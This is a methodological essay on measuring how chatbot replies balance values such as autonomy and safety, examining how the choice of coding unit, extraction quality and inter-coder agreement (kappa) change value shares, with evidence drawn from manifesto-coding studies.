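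Political scientists have met this problem in the Comparative Manifesto Project, which has coded the policy content of more than 3,000 election manifestos. Its left–right score, known as Rile, is the percentage of text units in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones. Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, describe a manifesto with 200 sentences, of which 100 lean right and none lean left, so it scores 50. If the party adds 50 sentences that are neither left nor right, the score drops to 40, as if the party had moved left.

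They compare three ways of combining the counts, where R and L are the numbers of right and left units and N is the number of all units:

- (R − L) / N, the project's own method, which neutral text pulls towards zero
- (R − L) / (R + L), which ignores neutral text
- log(R / L), their proposal, which also ignores neutral text and has no upper or lower limit

With two values, the middle formula is the value share on a different scale. For the reply about the keys, the value share is 0.6 and the formula gives (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, which equals 2 × 0.6 − 1. It therefore has the same weakness as the value share, which is 0% or 100% whenever only one value has codes. If neither reply has codes for autonomy, a reply with one code for safety gets the same share as a reply with 20.

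The logarithm separates those two replies. Lowe and colleagues add 0.5 to each count so that a zero doesn't break the formula, which gives −1.1 for the first reply and −3.7 for the second. Without that adjustment, the odds rule becomes addition on the log scale, so changing the unit adds log(k_a/k_b) to the result. The unit still affects the result, but by the same amount for balanced and one-sided replies, which makes the effect easier to estimate and compare.

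Coders also differ in how readily they decide that a unit expresses nothing. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) had three language models score 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election sentence by sentence. For both environmental protection and climate change, each model rated how much the sentence was about the issue and how supportive it was. GPT-4o judged about 4% of the 23,932 sentences to be on topic, compared with 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

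Corti and Siraj averaged a party's position over on-topic sentences only, and found that where GPT-4o gave a position, it agreed with the other models'. They averaged salience, meaning how much attention the party gives the issue, over all sentences, counting off-topic ones as zero. A model that is strict about which sentences count as on-topic therefore lowers the salience score, whatever the party wrote. Corti and Siraj describe how to handle off-topic sentences as unsettled, and they haven't tested their two choices against alternatives.

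A strict coder does not bias a value's share if it is equally strict about both values. If it is stricter about one, the odds change in the same way as they do with claims. For example, if a model finds 60% of the sentences that support autonomy and 80% of those that support safety, the odds of autonomy to safety are multiplied by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A true autonomy share of 60% would then be measured at about 53% on average.

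### One code or several

Many coding schemes allow only one code per unit. Under such a scheme, the coder has to choose a value for the third sentence, about the keys. Autonomy's share is 75% (three of four codes) if the coder chooses autonomy, 50% (two of four) if the coder chooses safety, and 62.5% if the code is split evenly between them. A rule that always keeps the first code would give 75%, and one that always keeps the last would give 50%, so autonomy's share would depend on the order of the two clauses.

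Dividing the text more finely makes this choice rarer, since fewer units hold two values. But if coders may give a unit several codes, it can also cause a weakly expressed value to be counted several times. In the list of seven claims, each of the three tests begins with the polite "ask him to take". A coder who thinks this wording shows a little respect for autonomy would add an autonomy code to all three claims, raising autonomy's share from 3 of 7 codes (43%) to 6 of 10 (60%). In sentence coding, the same judgement would not change the share, because the third sentence already has an autonomy code.

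### Evidence from election manifestos

The closest thing to a direct test of different units comes from the Manifesto Project. Its coders split each manifesto into quasi-sentences and assign each quasi-sentence one category from a list of 56. A quasi-sentence is a sentence, or part of one, that makes a single policy statement.

Benoit (2012), in *Day 6*, a set of lecture slides, includes a short passage from a New Zealand National Party manifesto with the project's own answers. The passage has five ordinary sentences. One of them starts with joblessness as a waste of productive effort and goes on to support full employment "and the dignity of labour". The project divides it into three quasi-sentences with three different codes and leaves the other four sentences whole, which makes seven units. The table compares the resulting shares with those from whole sentences, when each sentence keeps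 only its first or its last code:

| Category | Seven quasi-sentences | Five sentences, first code | Five sentences, last code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic orthodoxy | 29% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour groups | 29% | 20% | 40% |
| Productivity | 14% | 20% | 0% |
| Economic goals | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Corporatism | 14% | 20% | 20% |

In a passage this short, support for labour groups takes up 20%, 29% or 40% of the text depending on the unit, even though the meaning assigned to each phrase stays the same.

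Over whole manifestos, sentences and quasi-sentences give almost the same category percentages. Däubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012), in *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, recorded 8,481 coded quasi-sentences from 15 manifestos. They regrouped these into ordinary sentences and gave each sentence the code of its first quasi-sentence, its last, or one chosen at random. Under all three rules, the category percentages from the two units correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. In a regression, the sentence percentages explained 98% of the variation in the quasi-sentence percentages, and the slope did not differ detectably from 1, the value for perfect agreement. Rile scores from the two units also agreed very closely.

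Däubler and colleagues conclude that ordinary sentences are valid units for this kind of work. They had a practical reason to prefer sentences, because people disagree about where quasi-sentences begin and end. According to Benoit's slides, the project's trainee coders divided the same test text into anywhere from about 120 to 220 units. One sentence from an Australian party affirmed the need for both "production sustainability" and "environmental sustainability". The coder treated it as a single statement about the environment, but Däubler and colleagues point out that another coder could plausibly have split it at "and" and coded the first half as productivity.

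The study isolates the effect of unit boundaries well because both sets of codes come from the same original judgements. For the same reason, it can't show whether people who read whole sentences would have chosen different codes.

Däubler and colleagues compared the logarithms of the percentages, on axes that run from about 0.05% to 20% of a manifesto. Across such a wide range, two sets of figures can correlate almost perfectly even when individual categories shift. If the logged percentages had a standard deviation of 1, the unexplained 2% would amount to a typical difference of about 15%. A category with 10% of the sentences might then have 11.5% of the quasi-sentences, which is a small difference when describing a party's programme.

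### Automatic boundaries

Nikolaev and Papay (2025), in *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text*, trained a model on the Manifesto Project's data to divide raw text into statements and label them in one step. They then applied it to manifestos from countries absent from its training data, 41 countries in all. A statement counted as correct only if both its boundaries and its label matched the human coding.

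| Boundaries | F1 for statements | Correlation with true Rile scores |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 40.7 | 0.74 |
| Supplied from the human coding | 48.6 | 0.75 |

Without the true boundaries, the model scored almost eight points lower on individual statements but ranked the manifestos from left to right nearly as well. An earlier classifier given the true boundaries scored 44 on statements, but its correlation with Rile was slightly lower, at 0.71 to 0.73. Nikolaev and Papay suggest that their model's mistakes affect the left-right score less because it seldom labels a left-wing statement as neutral or right-wing.

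Their results for single countries show that accuracy on each unit is a poor guide to accuracy on the total, and vice versa. On Bulgarian manifestos, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 model reached an F1 of 40.1 on statements but a correlation of only 0.45 with the true Rile scores. Llama 3.1 8B, given 30 examples in its prompt, had an F1 of 24.9 but a correlation of 0.62.

Rile makes boundary errors look especially harmless because it sorts 56 categories into right, left and other, so a mix-up between two categories on the same side doesn't change the score. A comparison of autonomy with safety doesn't group values this way, so similar mix-ups could change the result. The correlations are also rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the manifestos. If a new unit multiplied the odds of every manifesto by the same amount, as the odds rule allows, all the scores could change while their order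 stayed the same.

### Why a short reply is different

The 15 manifestos contain an average of 565 quasi-sentences each. If one value has half of the codes in a text of that length, splitting a single statement that supports the other value into three lowers the first value's share from 50% to 49.8%. In the reply about the keys, splitting one list the same way lowers autonomy's share from 60% to 43%. Lists for different categories also tend to offset each other in a long text, while a four-sentence reply may contain only one list.

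Results can differ more between models when few units count. The three models in Corti and Siraj's panel differed most on Die PARTEI, a German satirical party whose manifesto has 43 sentences. Each model classified at most two of those sentences as on topic for either issue, and one model classified none as on topic for climate change. Many chatbot replies are shorter than that manifesto, so they may also have few units that count.

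The manifesto studies also change the unit much less than atomic extraction does. Däubler and colleagues mention a test excerpt from a British manifesto in which 83 sentences correspond to 112 quasi-sentences, or 1.35 per sentence, whereas factuality prompts often extract two to four claims per sentence. The last sentence of the New Zealand passage promises consultation between government departments, academic specialists and private industry, including farming and organised labour. It is one quasi-sentence, but many claim extractors would divide it by participant. Bulleted lists make sentences and claims differ greatly in chatbot replies, but they have little of this effect in the study because Däubler and colleagues counted each bullet as a sentence.

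They also assume, in a footnote, that differences between individual units don't matter, because coding is meant to produce totals for whole texts. That is reasonable for a party programme. But someone who wants to know how one reply balances two values has a total of only five or seven codes, so differences between individual units can matter.

Coding thousands of replies would solve part of the problem. If listing raises safety's share in some replies and autonomy's in others, the differences will largely cancel in the average. But if chatbots habitually list safeguards and state freedoms once, the differences won't cancel, and the odds from ten thousand replies will be off by the same factor as the odds from one. The slope of about 1 in the manifesto study suggests that parties have no strong habit of this kind, at least at the level of quasi-sentences. Researchers also can't solve the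 problem simply by asking for longer replies, because Nair and Wang found that models' value preferences at different lengths correlated only weakly.

### Studies that code the same text at several levels

No published study appears to have coded the same AI replies by sentence, by span and by claim and compared the resulting value shares. The closest is Chetvergov and colleagues' comparison of whole-answer and sentence-by-sentence scoring. It doesn't include claims, and because they averaged the sentence scores, it doesn't show how the choice of unit would change each value's share.

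*Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) labels the values of the people and organisations in news articles separately for single events, groups of related events and the whole article. Models generated most of the labels, and people checked the low-confidence ones.

The last stage of the work combines the labels from small units upwards and checks the levels for consistency, so the label on an article partly reflects the labels on its events. Comparing the levels to measure the effect of the unit would therefore probably understate how far independent coders would diverge. The labels also concern the values of people in the news, rather than the values that the writer of a piece of advice supports.

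### Emphasis or wordiness

The choice between 43% and 60% for the reply about the keys depends on whether the list of tests is real emphasis. One reason to think it is: the chatbot named three separate tests when it could have written "ask him to get checked". Each test would take some of the father's time and could end his driving. On this view, a method that gives the list one code hides how much he would have to accept for the sake of safety.

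The Manifesto Project rests on a similar idea, called saliency theory, which holds that parties rarely take openly opposite positions. They all favour prosperity and security but differ in which goals they talk about most, so the share of text on a goal is itself the party's position. Chatbots are similar in that few of their replies about an elderly driver will reject either autonomy or safety outright.

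Lowe and colleagues argue that each further mention adds less. If a party went from 50 sentences for European integration and 20 against in one manifesto to 50 and 21 in the next, it would hardly look like a change of policy, but going from 10 and 4 to 10 and 5 might. They connect this with a finding from the psychology of perception, that people notice changes in loudness or heat relative to the existing level. By the same reasoning, a reader would learn less about the chatbot's priorities from the third test on a list than from the first.

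They also set out conditions under which it makes sense to turn counts into percentages, including that units in the same category must be interchangeable. The four safety claims in the reply don't meet this condition very well. A road test checks the father's driving directly, a medication review might find nothing relevant to driving, and the remark about reaction time is a reason rather than a request.

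Corti and Siraj compared the attention each manifesto gives an issue with experts' ratings of how important the issue is to that party. The rank correlation was 0.45 for environmental protection and 0.04 for climate change. This is weak evidence against saliency theory, because the experts may have understood importance somewhat differently and averages over whole manifestos vary little between parties. But it does show that the amount of text on a subject can't simply stand in for its importance.

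Each value's share of the claims depends partly on how the reply is worded. Suppose a clinic offers a "full driving assessment" made up of a road test, an eye exam and a medication review. If the chatbot recommended that assessment by name instead of listing its three parts, the father would have the same things to do, but the number of claims would fall from seven to five and autonomy's share would rise from 43% to 60%.

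Removing items from the list, by contrast, gives a reason to count each one. If the chatbot dropped the eye exam and the medication review, the father would have less to do, but the share by sentence would stay the same. The family can also accept one test and refuse another, so the items are separate recommendations.

As a compromise, a list could count for more than one item but less than all of them. For example, a list of n items could count as log2(n + 1) units, so that one item counts as 1, three as 2 and seven as 3. In the reply about the keys, safety would then have three units, two for the list and one for the remark about reaction time, and autonomy's share would be 50%. The idea borrows from Lowe and colleagues' reasoning about repetition, but the formula is only an illustration, and nobody has tested whether it matches readers' impressions.

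Coding a list with a single purpose as one unit is the safer default when studying which value a reply puts first, because the result then depends less on whether the chatbot itemised its advice. A study of how many demands a reply makes for safety reasons should count the tests separately, and a count of three is more informative for that purpose than a share.

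## Checking the units and the codes

A project's value shares can be wrong whether it counts the list of tests once or three times. The extractor may have missed or changed something, and the coder may have misread the extracted text.

If the extractor drops "The decision is his" from the seven claims, two coders can still agree perfectly about the other six, but autonomy's share will be 33% (2/6) instead of 43% (3/7). Measures of agreement cover only the units that coders see, so they can't detect content that the extractor left out.

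The two kinds of error multiply. Let c be the proportion of a value's statements that the extractor keeps, and r the proportion of those that the coder labels correctly. If neither adds anything, then for two values a and b:

measured odds = true odds × (c_a / c_b) × (r_a / r_b)

Suppose autonomy and safety statements are equally common in a set of replies. If the extractor keeps 80% of the autonomy statements and 95% of the safety statements, and the coder recognises 75% and 90% of those, the ratio of autonomy to safety falls from 1 to 0.70 and autonomy's share falls from 50% to 41%. Checking only the coder would miss the extractor's bias and predict a share of 45%. The two biases can also run in opposite directions and cancel, which makes the share correct by luck.

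### Automatic scores for units

*FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores lists of claims on several measures. On most of these, GPT-4o mini gives a rating of low, medium or high. For atomicity and coverage, a program that picks out subjects and objects matched people's judgments better. The program counts a claim as atomic if it has one subject and one object, and gives a list high coverage if every subject and object in the original appears in the claims.

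To test the scores, the researchers made seven lists from each of ten claims, most of them with a deliberate fault such as an omission or an invented detail. Two annotators rated the lists. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | What it checks | Between the two people | Between people and the automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | Each claim contains a single fact | 0.73 | 0.44 |
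| Sufficiency | Each claim is clear without the original | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Fabrication | No claim adds or corrects anything | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Coverage | The claims together leave nothing out | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Redundancy | The claims don't repeat one another | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The automatic score for sufficiency is almost useless, but that matters little if coders can see the whole reply. Atomicity needs a different definition for value coding, because a statement that recommends all three tests has several objects and so is not atomic under the existing one, although keeping it whole may be right.

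Coverage and fabrication carry over best, if a person or a capable model judges meaning. Counting subjects and objects would not be enough, because "Ask him to take a road test" and "Make him take a road test" mention the same man and the same test. When Mitra and colleagues measured fabrication by counting new subjects and objects, the correlation with human ratings was 0.05 or less. They also count a claim as fabrication if it turns a condition into a fact, such as "He wants to continue" when the reply gives that only as a condition.

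They consider redundancy less important, and in their tests it hardly affected the verdicts. This makes sense in fact-checking when a text counts as true only if all its claims are true, since repeating a true claim doesn't change the verdict. Redundancy matters much more in a value share, where every repetition is counted.

### Completeness, correctness and entropy

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, uses three scores based on entailment. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained model, that the combined claims support the original text. Correctness is the proportion of claims that the original supports. The third score, semantic entropy, puts claims in the same group if one entails another, then calculates:

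entropy = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

Here P(C) is the proportion of claims in group C. With natural logarithms, seven distinct claims score 1.95, and repeating one of them lowers the score to 1.91. But finer division also raises the score, because joining the three tests into one claim leaves five claims and a score of 1.61. A value coder who chose the extractor with the highest entropy would therefore be choosing a unit without meaning to. In Huang's comparison, Llama 3.2 3B had by far the highest entropy but only 11% correctness.

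Huang reports no human ratings of the three scores. The test examples came from lists of claims that a model had written and checked, with faulty versions made by removing claims or adding others from elsewhere in the text. The trained model classified 99% of these examples correctly, but only 72% of those in MultiNLI, a general entailment dataset. Three models trained for that dataset exceeded 92% on it. Huang's model may therefore detect missing claims well but often miss subtle changes of meaning, such as advice turned into an order.

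The completeness and correctness questions are still the right ones to ask about value-laden statements. Long replies probably need more checking than short ones. In the study, lists that the checking model judged incomplete averaged 10.1 claims, compared with 6.1 for complete lists. Lists with overlapping claims averaged 10.9, compared with 3.3 for lists without them.

### Comparing a list with a reference

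*CREDENCE* introduces Semantic-F1, which compares a list of extracted claims with a reference list. A program converts every claim into an embedding and finds the most similar reference claim for each extracted claim. Precision is the average of these similarities, recall is the average similarity between each reference claim and its closest extracted claim, and F1 combines the two. Paraphrases therefore get credit even when they share few words with the reference.

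Several extracted claims can match the same reference claim, so the number of claims has little effect on the score. The five-claim and seven-claim versions of the reply about the keys would probably both score well whichever one was used as the reference, even though autonomy's share differs between them. When the researchers allowed each reference claim only one match, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on 100 Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.87 to 0.57.

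Human preferences offer weak support for Semantic-F1. Annotators compared 82 pairs of lists that Semantic-F1 and a word-overlap score had ranked differently. The majority sided with Semantic-F1 in 45 cases and with word overlap in 34, with three ties, a difference that could be due to chance. The grammar-based check for oversized claims did much better. On 200 hand-labelled sets of output, 94.2% of its flags were correct, and it caught 89.5% of the oversized claims.

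The other checks need changes before they suit advice:

- **Lost details.** *CREDENCE* measures the proportion of names, dates, numbers and similar details that survive extraction, and gives a perfect score to any text without them. The reply about the keys has none, so a list that left out "The decision is his" would still score 100%.
- **Repetition.** The program removes one of two claims if their similarity is at least 0.92. "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can reach about 0.94, although they report different events. Such cases were rare in its tests, but the claims about the road test, eye exam and medication review share most of their words, so the program might delete two of them.
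- **Force and attribution.** The extraction prompt forbids turning a reported intention into a fact, and a separate check looks for 27 reporting verbs such as "said" and "warned". A version for value coding would also look for words such as "should", "must" and "might". However, the same prompt splits sentences at "but" and "because", which removes contrasts and reasons that value coders need.

These scores are useful for finding lists that need closer checking, but none of them can replace a person who reads the reply and the list side by side.

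### What kappa measures

Once the units are fixed, researchers can measure how well two coders agree about them. Simple percentages are misleading because coders who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of units on which the coders agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

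Suppose two coders look for autonomy in 100 statements. Each finds it in ten, and six of those statements are the same. They agree on those six and on the 86 that neither marked, and disagree on the other eight, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. If each had found autonomy in 50 statements and they had still disagreed on eight, kappa would be 0.84.

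Kappa can be low for a rare value even when raw agreement is very high. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two models coded about 62,000 AI replies as "erasure" or "acknowledgment" and agreed on 97.0% of them, but kappa was 0.60 because only about 5% were erasure. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' written rules, had the same problem because most replies complied. It focused more on whether model judges agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

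### How well coders agree about values

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) studies advice to users. Its ValueJudge uses GPT-4.1-mini to identify which of Schwartz's ten values a text contains, then GPT-4.1 to judge whether the text encourages, discourages or neutrally discusses each one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) codes 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. These descriptions average 40 words, the same length as the reply about the keys. *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025) compares the coding of teachers' requests with the coding of the AI's replies, though it isn't about values.

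| Study | What coders labelled | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakshit and colleagues | Values present in a text | 0.75 | about 0.62 |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Values people want from AI | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| *How K-12 Educators Use AI* | Teachers' requests | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| *How K-12 Educators Use AI* | AI replies to teachers | 0.30 | 0.34 |

For ValueJudge, kappa between human coders rose to 0.81 when they also labelled the stance towards each value, which seems a harder task. If both figures come from the same texts, raw agreement can't have risen, since coders who agree on a stance also agree that the value is present. Kappa can still rise because chance agreement is lower with more labels, which makes a kappa for two labels hard to compare with one for four. The model's figure comes from 240 examples, and Rakshit and colleagues warn that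 ValueJudge may miss implicit or culture-specific values.

In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, the model agreed with a person slightly better than two people agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because the first human coder had seen the model's results before completing the final coding, which may have raised their agreement. The model also assigned codes more liberally, so its counts were higher, though nine of its ten most common values matched the human coder's. The two people disagreed largely because each consistently interpreted certain codes, such as customisation, differently from the other. Discussing the written rules could resolve that kind of disagreement.

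People also disagree when they have to choose a single main value. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, had two people label each of 1,000 short Russian texts with one of Schwartz's ten values. The two labels matched for 62.4% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.58. Agreement on ordinary advice may be lower, because the researchers selected texts on which two models already agreed. At least one person supported the models' choice for 95% of the texts, so many of the disagreements were probably about which of two plausible values was the main one.

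The same study shows that coding errors don't necessarily cancel in a large sample. Twenty models, many of them fairly small, chose the reference value for about 68% of the texts. Together they overstated the share of the family of values that includes self-direction by 4.9 percentage points, and understated the share of the family that includes security by 3.0 points. Models that made similar errors when coding advice about driving might overstate autonomy and understate safety, but this would need testing because the families also contain other values, such as pleasure and tradition.

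High agreement between models can't replace comparison with people, because models can share a mistake. In *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a study of emotional support, codings by several models had an average kappa of 0.63 for ten detailed codes and 0.72 when the researchers merged them into three. Merging helped, as it did for experts coding news, but the researchers note that consistency among AI coders doesn't establish that the codes are valid.

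### How liberal coding inflates minor values

A liberal coder records a value when unsure whether a unit expresses it. More of these extra codes go to the less common value, because most units express the other value and each of those units is another chance to add a doubtful code.

A hypothetical reply has one sentence that leaves the decision to the father and another that lists nine safeguards. The coder finds every value but also adds autonomy to 10% of the units that express only safety, and safety to 10% of those that express only autonomy. If the units are sentences, the extra codes balance on average and autonomy keeps its true share of 50%. If the units are claims, one expresses autonomy and nine express safety, so autonomy's true share is 10%. On average, the coder gives autonomy 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 codes and safety 9 + 0.1 = 9.1, so autonomy's measured share is about 17%.

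Dividing a reply into more units also makes it more likely that a coder will assign it a value the text doesn't support. If a coder wrongly finds tradition in 5% of units, and the errors are independent, a reply with four sentences has a 19% chance of at least one such error. A reply with 20 claims has a 64% chance. A report that recorded only whether each value was present or absent in a reply would then list tradition for most replies with 20 claims.

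Researchers can estimate the inflation from a sample that people have coded carefully. If f is the proportion of units without a value to which the coder wrongly adds it, and r is the proportion of units with the value that the coder finds, then:

true proportion = (measured proportion − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the coder marks 1.9 of ten claims for autonomy, f is 0.1 and r is 1, so the true proportion is (0.19 − 0.10)/0.90, or 10%. This correction works for averages over many replies, but it can't show which codes in a single reply are wrong. It also needs human codes that people accept as correct.

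### A checking procedure

The following steps are a recommendation drawn from this evidence. No study has tested them together.

1. **Fix the unit and the denominator before coding.** Write down how to treat lists, headings, repeated statements and units with no value, and whether the share will use all units or only coded ones. Also decide when a model is accurate enough to code the rest. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study that needed codes for 17,930 turns of conversation, set a rule before anyone saw the scores. A model qualified for a code if its agreement with the human answer key was within 0.05 of the agreement between two people.

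2. **Test coverage by hand on a sample.** Have two people mark every value-laden statement in the original replies before they see the extractor's list, then calculate the proportion it kept for each value. Element-level coverage does something similar for verifiable facts. The sample must be large enough to compare values. If the extractor keeps 45 of 50 autonomy statements, its true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

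3. **Remove unsupported units.** Compare each unit with the reply and look for added values, stronger or weaker advice, and conditions that have become facts. If a faulty unit is a distorted version of a real statement, replace it with the original words, because deleting it would lower coverage. Then calculate coverage again.

4. **Code at two granularities.** Sentences and claims are a practical pair. People should code a sample of both without seeing the model's answers. In *How K-12 Educators Use AI*, human agreement on AI replies was 0.30 in blind coding but 0.83 in the verification stage, so approving a suggested code is a much weaker test. Report kappa for each value, along with how many times each coder used it, since a difference in those counts reveals liberal coding.

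5. **Report whether the leading value changes.** Give both shares, and say which value leads at each granularity.

The reply about the keys has more sentences coded for autonomy but more claims coded for safety, so its leading value depends on the unit. If a reply instead had one sentence about the father's right to decide and ten about crash risks, safety would lead either way. Across 200 replies, a researcher could report how many have a leading value that changes with the unit. If five do, the choice of unit hardly affects which value usually comes first, but if 80 do, the researcher has to name the unit in any general statement about the chatbot's priorities.
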